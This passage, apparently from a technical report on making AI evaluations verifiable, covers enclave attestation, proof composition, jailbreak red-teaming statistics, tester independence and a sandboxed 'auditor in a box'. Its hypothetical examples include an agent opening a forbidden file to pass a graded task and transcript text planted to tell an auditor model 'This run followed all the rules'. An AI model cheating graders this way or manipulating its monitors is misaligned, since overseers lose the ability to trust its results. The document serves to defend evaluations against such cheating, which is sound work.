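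Independence from the developer is harder still to establish. In August 2026, OpenAI said it would have government agencies and "select AI safety organizations" test Astra's capabilities, so the company under test chose at least some of its testers. For jailbreak testing, OpenAI values long relationships because experienced testers already know its policies and safeguards. That familiarity is an advantage, but a team that hopes for another contract also has a reason not to embarrass its client. Signatures can't show whether the testers' familiarity or their hope for more work had more influence on the result.

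### A flaw can be replayed, but its absence can't

If one of the ten testers gets the agent to send the card details, most of these doubts stop mattering, because the tester's identity, skill and tools don't affect whether the result can be reproduced. A checker can set up the same system, send the same messages and see whether the agent sends them again. Because replies vary at random, the checker should repeat this perhaps 20 times and report how often the agent sends the card details.

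A checker needs the original system, because an attack that fails on the patched product may still have been genuine. The developer therefore has to keep the old weights and safeguards. By the time GPT-5.6 launched, for example, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks that AISI reported. Publishing the attack may be dangerous, so the tester can instead publish a hash of it. Measured software in an enclave can later repeat the attack and release only the success rate.

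"No serious flaw found" can't be checked this way, because there is nothing to replay. The Astra card shows how little such a statement may rule out. The four private organisations found no jailbreak that met the criteria, but OpenAI also reports that its internal searches found additional jailbreaks that produced help with developing exploits. The internal team could see the model's reasoning and OpenAI's internal safeguard policies. OpenAI doesn't say whether these jailbreaks would have met the criteria for the private tests, so the two results may be compatible. Still, a reader who saw only the first result would think the safeguards were stronger than they were.

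Statistics can give a negative finding a more exact meaning, with the same arithmetic as for spot checks of an agent's steps. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that all 300 fail is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

If 300 attempts produce no successes, the success rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. This upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts.

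The calculation requires independent attempts, and a tester who has just failed with one idea will often try something similar. If each of ten testers makes 30 attempts, and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of one person's attempts, the effective number of attempts is approximately

300 / (1 + 29ρ).

| How similar the attempts are | Effective number of attempts | Upper limit on the success rate |
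|---|---|---|
| All 300 are independent | 300 | 1% |
| Each person's attempts are slightly alike (ρ = 0.1) | 77 | 4% |
| Each person repeats one idea | 10 | 26% |
| All ten people repeat the same idea | 1 | 95% |

A log can prove that the 300 attempts took place, but not which row applies. Comparing the messages would give a rough idea, although two messages can look different yet rely on the same trick.

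The limit also applies only to attempts like the ones these testers made. A real attacker may be more skilled or more persistent. If the true success rate is 0.5%, there is a 22% chance that all 300 attempts fail, but a more than 99% chance that an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts succeeds at least once. With a universal jailbreak, one success may be enough, because other people can copy it.

The time testers need to find their first jailbreak is a more informative measure. Computer Weekly reports that AISI's red-teamers needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak in earlier models and several hours in later ones. The same institute tested successive generations, so its skill is unlikely to have fallen enough to explain the increase. Time-stamped logs could support a measurement of this time if the testers did most of their work through the gateway.

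VPN Central's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.5 Bio Bug Bounty to Test Universal Jailbreak Risks* describes an OpenAI bounty programme that ran from April to July 2026 and offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5's biology safeguards. If such a programme produces no winner, readers also need to know how many people took part and how long they spent on it.

### Human graders and studies of human performance

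People also grade results, as AVERI's staff did in the Gemini pilot. An evaluator can bind the answers each grader saw, the scoring guide, and a signed score that the grader submits before seeing anyone else's. This prevents later changes but doesn't show that the grader read the answers carefully.

Having two people grade every answer helps, as long as the evaluator reports how much more often they agree than they would by chance. Suppose each grader calls 90% of the answers harmless, and they agree on 90% of the answers. Two people who assigned those marks at random would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so the graders have achieved less than half of the possible improvement over chance. The evaluator can also show a grader the same answer twice, some days apart, and publish how often the mark changes.

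An uplift study measures how much a model helps people with a task, such as planning a laboratory procedure. Researchers typically give one group the model, give another group only ordinary resources such as a search engine, and compare the results. They can commit to a random assignment before meeting the participants, so that nobody can put the strongest people in whichever group suits the sponsor. A gateway can record everything the first group asks the model.

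The second group's behavior is much harder to record, because a participant can consult another AI model on a phone. Suppose 40% of people succeed with the model and 20% without it, an uplift of 20 percentage points. If a quarter of the second group secretly uses an equally good model, its success rate rises to 25% and the measured uplift falls to 15 points. With 50 people in each group, the chance of a statistically significant result falls from about 61% to 37%. A finding of "no significant uplift" may therefore be due to a small study or cheating, even if every signature is valid. Low effort by participants can also hide a real effect.

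### Replacing people with models

An evaluator can avoid many of these problems by using a model as the tester, because a checker can replay the model's attacks just like the agent's own steps. The number of attempts is exact, and no undisclosed person is helping. OpenAI already does much of its testing this way. In one of the Astra evaluations, attacker models probe the target over several messages and adapt to its replies. The target passes only if it withstands all *n* attempts in the budget. This reflects the threat from a persistent attacker more closely than an average success rate would.

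The result then measures resistance to those attacker models. OpenAI also trains Astra against automated attackers, so Astra could get good at resisting their particular style. To check for this, OpenAI took half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests from an attacker it hadn't used to generate training data. That is a sensible precaution, but human attackers may differ from both the training attackers and the one held out for testing.

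The GPT-5.6 tests suggest that skilled people find jailbreaks that automated search misses. The automated search used 700,000 GPU-hours, or about 80 years on a single GPU. With the best universal jailbreak from this search, and with OpenAI's safeguards blocking dangerous replies, the model solved 10.0% of the tasks in CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. It solved none after further improvements to the safeguards. AISI's testers found universal jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. OpenAI doesn't give the order of events, so AISI may have found some of them before those improvements, but AISI expected further testing to turn up similar ones. An attested automated search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that skilled people would also fail.

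Simulated users also change the measurement in other ways. A model playing a confused customer may write more clearly than a real customer, and it doesn't get tired or distracted. Replacing people with models hardly makes sense in an uplift study, because a model playing a beginner already has much of the knowledge a real beginner lacks.

Model judges can grade far more answers than people can. For example, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested Astra with safeguards on a set of biology requests. The system refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio had marked for refusal, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The refusals include replies that a jury of models judged to contain no substantive answer, so the percentage depends partly on what the jury counts as substantive. Binding the score to that jury wouldn't show that its judgments are right, so experts still have to grade a random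 sample of the same replies.

### Institutions that vouch for the testers

Where proof is impossible, readers have to rely on institutions. The most detailed recent proposal for controlling outside testers comes from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, drew on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts, with support from Google. They use three levels of access:

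- **Black-box:** the tester can only send requests and read the replies.
- **Grey-box:** the tester also gets partial access to the model's internals, such as the probabilities of its output tokens.
- **White-box:** the tester has full access to the weights, training data and development documents.

For each kind of access, Hurel and colleagues rate risks such as theft of the model and recommend safeguards. These include security screening of testers, session logs, hardware keys, credentials that expire automatically, and enclaves for access to the weights. The safeguards mainly protect the developer's secrets, but the screening, hardware keys and session logs also provide most of what the binding procedure needs. The signed result should also include the access level, because limited access can prevent testers from finding flaws.

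They recommend that contracts require evaluators to destroy data to prevent theft, which could make results harder to check. The hashes of an attack would remain, but nobody could replay it. A sealed copy held by a third party would protect the developer's secrets and still allow a later check.

None of this establishes that the testers are competent or independent. Hurel and colleagues found no shared international standard even for access, and describe current access decisions as ad hoc. EU law requires conformity assessments for AI systems in high-risk uses, and officially designated bodies carry out some of them. For the most powerful general-purpose models, a code of practice commits its signatories to giving independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", but how much is sufficient remains unclear.

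Accreditation could fill part of this gap. An accrediting body could examine a team's methods, test the team regularly on systems with planted weaknesses, and sign the team's key with an expiry date. The evaluation could then carry evidence that an accredited team did the work. The reader would have to trust the accrediting body, and would know only that the team was competent when last examined.

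Rules on conflicts of interest can reduce the pressure on testers. They could forbid testers to own shares in the developer, set a fee that doesn't depend on the findings, and guarantee the right to publish. But they depend on people disclosing their interests honestly. Random assignment is easier to verify. If testers are selected using a public random number drawn after the list of accredited teams is final, anyone can repeat the selection and see that the developer didn't choose them. This is probably the most useful part of independence that an evaluator can attest.

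Government institutes may need a developer's cooperation even though they don't need its fee. Anthropic describes its work with CAISI and AISI as voluntary, so an institute that causes too much trouble could lose access. So far this hasn't prevented unwelcome findings. OpenAI's own report on GPT-5.6 discloses that AISI found universal jailbreaks and expected to find more. A company has little reason to invent such a result, so readers can accept it on weaker evidence than they would need for a claim that nobody found anything.

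## How do separate proofs combine into a claim about a whole evaluation?

Suppose the browsing agent's evaluator has collected enclave signatures for the model's steps, notarised sessions for the web pages, and a signed score from a measured grader. Each item supports a narrow claim, such as that a particular server sent a particular page. A broader claim, such as that the agent passed 130 of the 200 tasks, also depends on whether the items come from the same evaluation and whether everyone the reader has to trust is trustworthy.

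### The composition theorem

As part of VET, Grigor and colleagues prove a theorem about how separate proofs combine. They treat the model and each tool as separate components of an agent. Each component has a proof system, which consists of a method for producing evidence and a method for checking it. Let Adv(*k*) be the set of adversaries that component *k*'s proof system withstands. For notarised web pages, this set includes a developer acting alone but not one who colludes with the notary.

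The reader checks every piece of evidence separately, then checks that the pieces form a consistent transcript. The model's input at step 17, for example, must contain exactly the responses that the evidence shows for steps 1 to 16. The theorem requires each proof system to be complete, which means that honest evidence always passes, and sound, which means that false evidence has only a negligible chance of passing. The combined check is then complete, and it is sound against

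Adv(agent) = Adv(model) ∩ Adv(tool 1) ∩ Adv(tool 2) ∩ …

The symbol ∩ means that an adversary must be in all of the sets, so the whole is secure only against adversaries that every component withstands.

Suppose the combined check accepts an output that the agent never produced. Since the transcript is consistent, at least one piece of evidence must be false and still have passed its own check. The probability that this happens is at most the sum of the probabilities for the individual pieces. The browsing evaluation has 15,800 pieces of evidence, one for each of its 8,000 model steps and 7,800 responses. If an adversary can forge each piece with a probability of at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the probability that any piece is forged is below 2⁻⁸⁶.

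Relying on several people or companies adds much more risk. If a reader thinks that each of five independent parties is 95% likely to be honest, the chance that all five are honest is only 77%. Strengthening one component also doesn't strengthen the others. An evaluator who replaces the model's enclave with a cryptographic proof no longer needs to trust the chip maker for the model's steps, but a developer who colludes with the notary can still invent web pages.

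Requiring two kinds of evidence for the *same* component makes cheating harder. If the reader accepts a model step only when chips from two different makers have attested it, a cheat has to defeat both chips' attestation. Duplicate evidence is therefore most useful for the component the reader trusts least.

The theorem keeps VET's assumption that outside components behave as specified and don't collude with whoever runs the agent. It also allows for the agent's host delaying or withholding results, and covers only the results the host eventually delivers. In the formal definition, an output is authentic if some valid run contains it. A developer could pick results from many attempts and still meet this definition for each of the 200 tasks.

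The definition also covers only a single model that calls its tools one after another. It doesn't cover agents that work in parallel or direct other agents, which Grigor and colleagues leave to future research, so an evaluator who tests a team of agents can't apply the theorem directly.

To do the combined check, a reader needs to know how to check each component. VET puts this information in an Agent Identity Document, which lists every component with its proof system and the necessary public keys. The hash of the document identifies the agent. If the evaluator publishes the hash before the run, the developer can't switch to a friendlier notary afterwards.

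### Valid pieces from different runs

A consistent transcript doesn't guarantee that all the evidence came from one run. Suppose the agent attempts task 112 twice. In the first attempt, it reads the answer from a file it shouldn't have opened, and the grader awards a pass. In the second, it follows the rules and fails. If the grader signs only the task number and the score, the developer can publish the second transcript with the first score, and every signature will be valid.

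The developer can also splice within a task by asking the model for two replies at every step and continuing with the better one. Suppose each reply has a 2% chance of containing a fatal mistake. A normal run of 40 steps then succeeds 45% of the time (0.98⁴⁰). If the two replies are independent and the developer recognises the mistakes, a step fails only when both replies are bad. The chance of that is 0.04% per step, so the success rate rises to 98%. The transcript is still consistent, and the committed model wrote every reply in it.

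To prevent this, whoever vouches for a step should sign a common label along with the hashes of the step's input and output:

- **A run identifier**, which is new for every attempt at a task, prevents anyone from combining evidence from different attempts.
- **A step number** reveals missing or reordered steps. The enclave must sign each number only once per run, otherwise the developer can still ask for two replies.
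- **A fresh random value**, which the evaluator chooses just before the run, rules out evidence from before that moment.

Cryptographic proofs can include the same label in the statement they prove. The grader's signature must cover both the label and the final hash of the transcript. If the evaluator also enters that hash in a transparency log straight away, the random value fixes the earliest time the run could have started, and the log entry fixes the latest time it could have ended. This limits how many attempts the developer could have made in between.

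Systems for controlling what agents may do use similar labels. In *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026), every piece of evidence carries an expiry time and the identifier of one requested action, both covered by the signature, so nobody can reuse it for another action. *Authenticated Workflows* (2026) detects repeated steps with a hash chain and increasing sequence numbers. In *Binding Agent ID* (2025), each step's proof also checks the previous one, so the last proof confirms the whole sequence. That proof is between 150 and 250 kilobytes regardless of the number of steps.

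When an enclave attestation is combined with a cryptographic proof, an attacker might replace either one. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (Gopalakrishna, 2026) solves this for agents that have to prove a fact about private data, such as that an order is below a client's limit. The attestation contains a hash of the committed data, the rule, the order and a random value, and the proof incorporates a hash of the attestation. Both must use the same random value with the same expiry time, or an attacker could pair a new attestation with an old proof that is still valid.

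Gopalakrishna tested this with a mock attestation service, so the tests show that the checks work together, but not that real hardware would withstand an attack. An early version rejected every proof when nobody had registered an expected measurement, because the prover included the attestation and the checker left it out. Evaluators therefore need to decide in advance which evidence belongs to each step.

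The separate proofs must also encode the data they share in exactly the same way. If the notary signs a page with one kind of line break and the harness records it with another, the two hashes will differ even though the text is the same. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) requires a single canonical encoding for this reason.

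### Chaining attested computations

Many evaluations involve several parties with secrets, such as the developer, the evaluator, and a separate company that supplies the grader. *Cove* (2026) points out that earlier work built a custom protocol for each such audit. Its framework instead assembles audits from attested computations that evaluators can reuse in different combinations.

Cove applies this to three cases of increasing complexity: inference with attested evidence of the model's capabilities, confidential benchmarks, and capability checks between two parties. The open-source implementation runs on Intel processors through the dstack framework. According to *Dstack* (2025), the framework lets the same containers run in different kinds of enclave. The end-to-end demonstration covered only a confidential benchmark, so it provides little evidence about the parts of an agent evaluation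 that are hardest to attest, such as live websites and human testers.

A shared hash can link separate proofs. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026), a different system from *Attestable Audits*, uses this method for software whose source code is secret. One enclave compiles the source code and signs the source hash together with the measurement of the finished program. A second enclave runs automated checks on the same source, such as AI code review and fuzzing (feeding a program unusual inputs to make it fail), and signs the source hash together with the verdict. By matching the two hashes, a reader can connect the running program to the verdict without seeing the code.

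This could have helped in the Gemini pilot, where nobody outside Google inspected all of the code that handled AVERI's prompts. The reader would then rely on the automated checks to find, for example, a hidden function that copies the prompts elsewhere.

A chain also has to specify how data may move between its stages. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) criticises the Cocos AI platform, whose manifest lists the programs and datasets in a joint computation but not which of them may exchange data. In the browsing evaluation, such a list could correctly name the sandbox and the grader even if the agent had access to the grader's answers.

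### An auditor in a box

Some questions about a run require someone to read the transcript, such as whether the agent cheated. The developer may want to keep the transcript secret because it contains a proprietary system prompt or dangerous information. An "auditor in a box" is a language model in an enclave that reads the private transcript and releases only an agreed verdict. For the browsing agent, the audit could go as follows:

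1. The developer and the evaluator agree on the auditor model, its instructions, the questions and the permitted answers, and both sign the list.
2. The enclave loads the auditor and attests to its software. The developer then sends the encrypted transcript.
3. The enclave hashes the transcript and compares the result with the final hash published after the run. Without this step, the developer could submit a different transcript.
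4. The auditor answers the questions. A simple filter blocks everything except the permitted answers.
5. The enclave signs each answer together with the question, the run identifier and the transcript hash, then deletes the transcript.

*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) presents a similar system for checking private software. The auditor can answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", so each answer reveals at most two bits. A limit of 40 questions therefore caps the leak at 80 bits. One verdict on each of the 200 browsing transcripts would reveal at most 400 bits, enough for a short password but not for a system prompt.

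The narrow choice of answers matters because an enclave alone doesn't stop a model from revealing secrets in its output. Duddu and He (2026) allow free-text answers in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, so they have to train the model to resist leaking and add a monitor that rewrites suspicious replies.

Rowstron tested the system on the code for 21 published computer science papers. When given the wrong paper, the system always answered correctly that the code did not implement what the paper described. Three other questions were only about the code, such as whether anyone had tested it, so the wrong paper should not have affected the answers, but 18 of the 63 changed. Rowstron reports that under 20% changed, which is true only as a share of the answers to all five questions, and says the changes seem to be borderline cases. A question such as "Did the agent cheat?"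 will also have borderline cases, so an evaluator should repeat the audit and report how often the verdict changes.

The experiment emulated the enclave and used Gemini, running on Google's servers, as the auditor's language model. The code was therefore hidden from the person asking the questions but not from Google. A smaller open model could run entirely inside the enclave, though Rowstron expects it to be a weaker auditor.

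An auditor in a box requires the reader to trust several things that a fixed checking program does not: that the auditor model understands the transcript, that its instructions are fair, that the filter works, and that the model resists manipulation. A browsing transcript contains text from the tested agent and from websites, either of which could include a message to the auditor, such as "This run followed all the rules." If the model is open, the developer can practise such tricks on its own copy. Drawing the auditor at random from several approved models, after the developer has committed to the transcript, makes this harder.

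In Rowstron's system, the data owner commits to a hash of every file before the audit starts, so attempted manipulation leaves permanent evidence. This evidence deters cheating only if someone, such as a court, may later read the files.

### What the record of one run should contain

Evaluators can build most of the record from existing formats. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has an attestation architecture called RATS. In RATS, an attester produces evidence about its own state, a verifier compares that evidence with expected values, and a relying party uses the verdict. An in-toto statement, a format from software security, identifies a subject by its hash and contains structured claims about it.

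*Agent Auditing Architecture* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes using RATS for evidence about the machine that produced a record, and SCITT, an IETF design for transparency logs, to stop anyone from later denying that the record existed. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) adapts in-toto statements to coding agents. Its statement links a program change to the hashes of the agent sessions that produced it, and records the model, harness, responsible person, and start and end times. The paper describes the design but doesn't report any use of it.

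An evaluation could use the same structure, with one record per attempt at a task:

| Part of the record | Contents |
|---|---|
| Subject | Final transcript hash and final disk hash |
| Run | Run identifier, task number, random value, start and end times |
| Agent | Weight hash, system prompt, scaffold, tools, settings and safeguards |
| Test | Hashes of the environment, grader, network rules and resource limits |
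| Steps | Hashes of each input and output, with the type of evidence for each or "none" |
| Result | Grader's signed score, time-outs and errors |
| Machines | RATS evidence for every enclave |
| Log receipt | Confirmation that a transparency log accepted the record, with the time |

IETF's *Verifiable ACRs* (2026), a working draft, defines a common transcript format for messages, tool calls, reasoning and system events from different companies' agents. Birkholz, Heldt and Steele published a newer version, *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*, in August 2026.

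The record should distinguish what the agent was allowed to do from what it did. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández warn that evidence of a policy allowing a request isn't evidence that the agent carried it out. A signed permission to book a ticket therefore doesn't belong in the "Result" row.

Kainan and Hershman stress that a valid signature doesn't show that a record is complete or that its claims are true, and doesn't prevent anyone from deleting the record. Logs with strict rules can help with missing entries. Emirdag (2026), in *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT*, proposes that the log check the hash chain, the order of events and the completeness of the sequence before it accepts a record. An independent custodian runs the log, not the agent's operator. *NovaFabric* (2026), a recorder for agent runs, doesn't yet anchor its ledger outside the operator's system. According to its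 documentation, the ledger therefore proves internal consistency but provides no independent witness.

### Whom the reader has to trust

The table shows one reasonable arrangement for the browsing evaluation. The agent uses an outside company's search service and adds tickets to a test account's basket on a live website.

| Part of the run | Mechanism | What it proves | Who must be trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
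| Weights, tasks and grading script | Hashes in a public log before the run | Nobody replaced them later | The log's operator and those who monitor the log |
| Model steps | Enclave that signs every output | The committed model produced each output from the recorded input | Makers of the processor and GPU, people with physical access, reviewers of the code |
| Harness and transcript | Measured gateway | The published code built the inputs and recorded the messages | Maker of the processor, people with physical access, reviewers of the code |
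| Search results | Enclave proxy | The search company sent these results | As for the harness, plus certificate authorities and the search company |
| Live web pages | Notarised sessions | The named server sent each page | The notary, certificate authorities and the website |
| Ticket in the basket | Notarised account page | The website displayed this basket | The notary, certificate authorities and the website |
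| Score | Measured grader | The published script gave this score | As for the harness, plus the script's author |
| Verdict on a private transcript | Auditor in a box | The agreed model gave this verdict | As for the model steps, plus the auditor model's judgement |

Human testers would add whoever vouches for their skill and independence.

Five of the eight rows depend on chip makers and on the physical security of the machines. Grigor and colleagues warn that enclaves remain vulnerable to attacks that extract their keys. An attacker with a chip's signing key can sign an attestation for software that never ran. If the reader accepts any genuine chip in any role, the attacker can forge the evidence for all five rows with one stolen key. An attacker who reads other data from an enclave may learn the developer's secrets, but the score can still be sound.

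Evaluators can reduce this risk by listing in advance which chip will do which job and by keeping the machines in a building the developer doesn't control. If the two sides don't trust any of the same chips, they need an approach like the one Cankaya proposes.

### How missing evidence affects the score

Some evidence will be missing in practice, perhaps because a notary went offline or a page was too large. Suppose a task counts as authenticated only if every part of it has valid evidence, and the 200 tasks turn out as follows:

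| | Passes | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticated | 90 | 50 |
| Unauthenticated | 40 | 20 |

The recorded score is (90 + 40) / 200 = 65%. A reader who gives no weight to the 60 unauthenticated outcomes can still work out a range. The score would be 90 / 200 = 45% if all 60 were failures and 150 / 200 = 75% if all 60 were passes.

A claim about what the agent can do has to rest on the lower end of the range, so the evidence supports saying that the agent passed at least 45% of the tasks, but not that it passed at least 60%. If the tasks tested a dangerous ability, a claim that the agent is safe because it can't do them has to rest on the upper end, and the developer could claim only that the agent succeeded on at most 75% of them. A claim of safety has to rest on the lower end when a pass means that the agent behaved safely, for instance by ignoring malicious instructions on a web page.

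Excluding the unauthenticated tasks gives 90 / 140 = 64%, which is almost the recorded score, but this assumes that missing evidence is unrelated to the outcome. That assumption can fail because long, complicated websites may cause trouble for both the agent and the notary, and because a dishonest developer can suppress evidence for chosen tasks.

Small gaps in the evidence quickly widen the range. In this example, each task has 39 responses between its 40 model steps. If 99.1% of responses have valid evidence and failures are independent, only about 70% of tasks are fully authenticated. To authenticate 95% of tasks, the evaluator needs valid evidence for nearly 99.9% of responses.

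The claim determines which missing evidence is most worth obtaining. Evidence for the 40 unauthenticated passes would raise only the lower end, from 45% to 65%, while evidence for the 20 unauthenticated failures would reduce only the upper end, from 75% to 65%. A developer therefore has little reason to obtain evidence of failures when trying to demonstrate an ability, or of passes when trying to show that a dangerous ability is absent.

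Readers who trust different parties will get different ranges from the same records. Suppose one notary signed pages for 30 of the authenticated passes and 10 of the authenticated failures. For a reader who doesn't trust that notary, the range widens to between 30% and 80%. The reader can calculate this without asking the evaluator, because the records include the evidence for each step.

The range describes the 200 recorded outcomes, not the agent's average over many runs. It also relies on the grader's decisions, so a ticket for the wrong day still counts as an authenticated pass if the script accepts it. And readers can't tell from the record of one run how many other runs the developer discarded.
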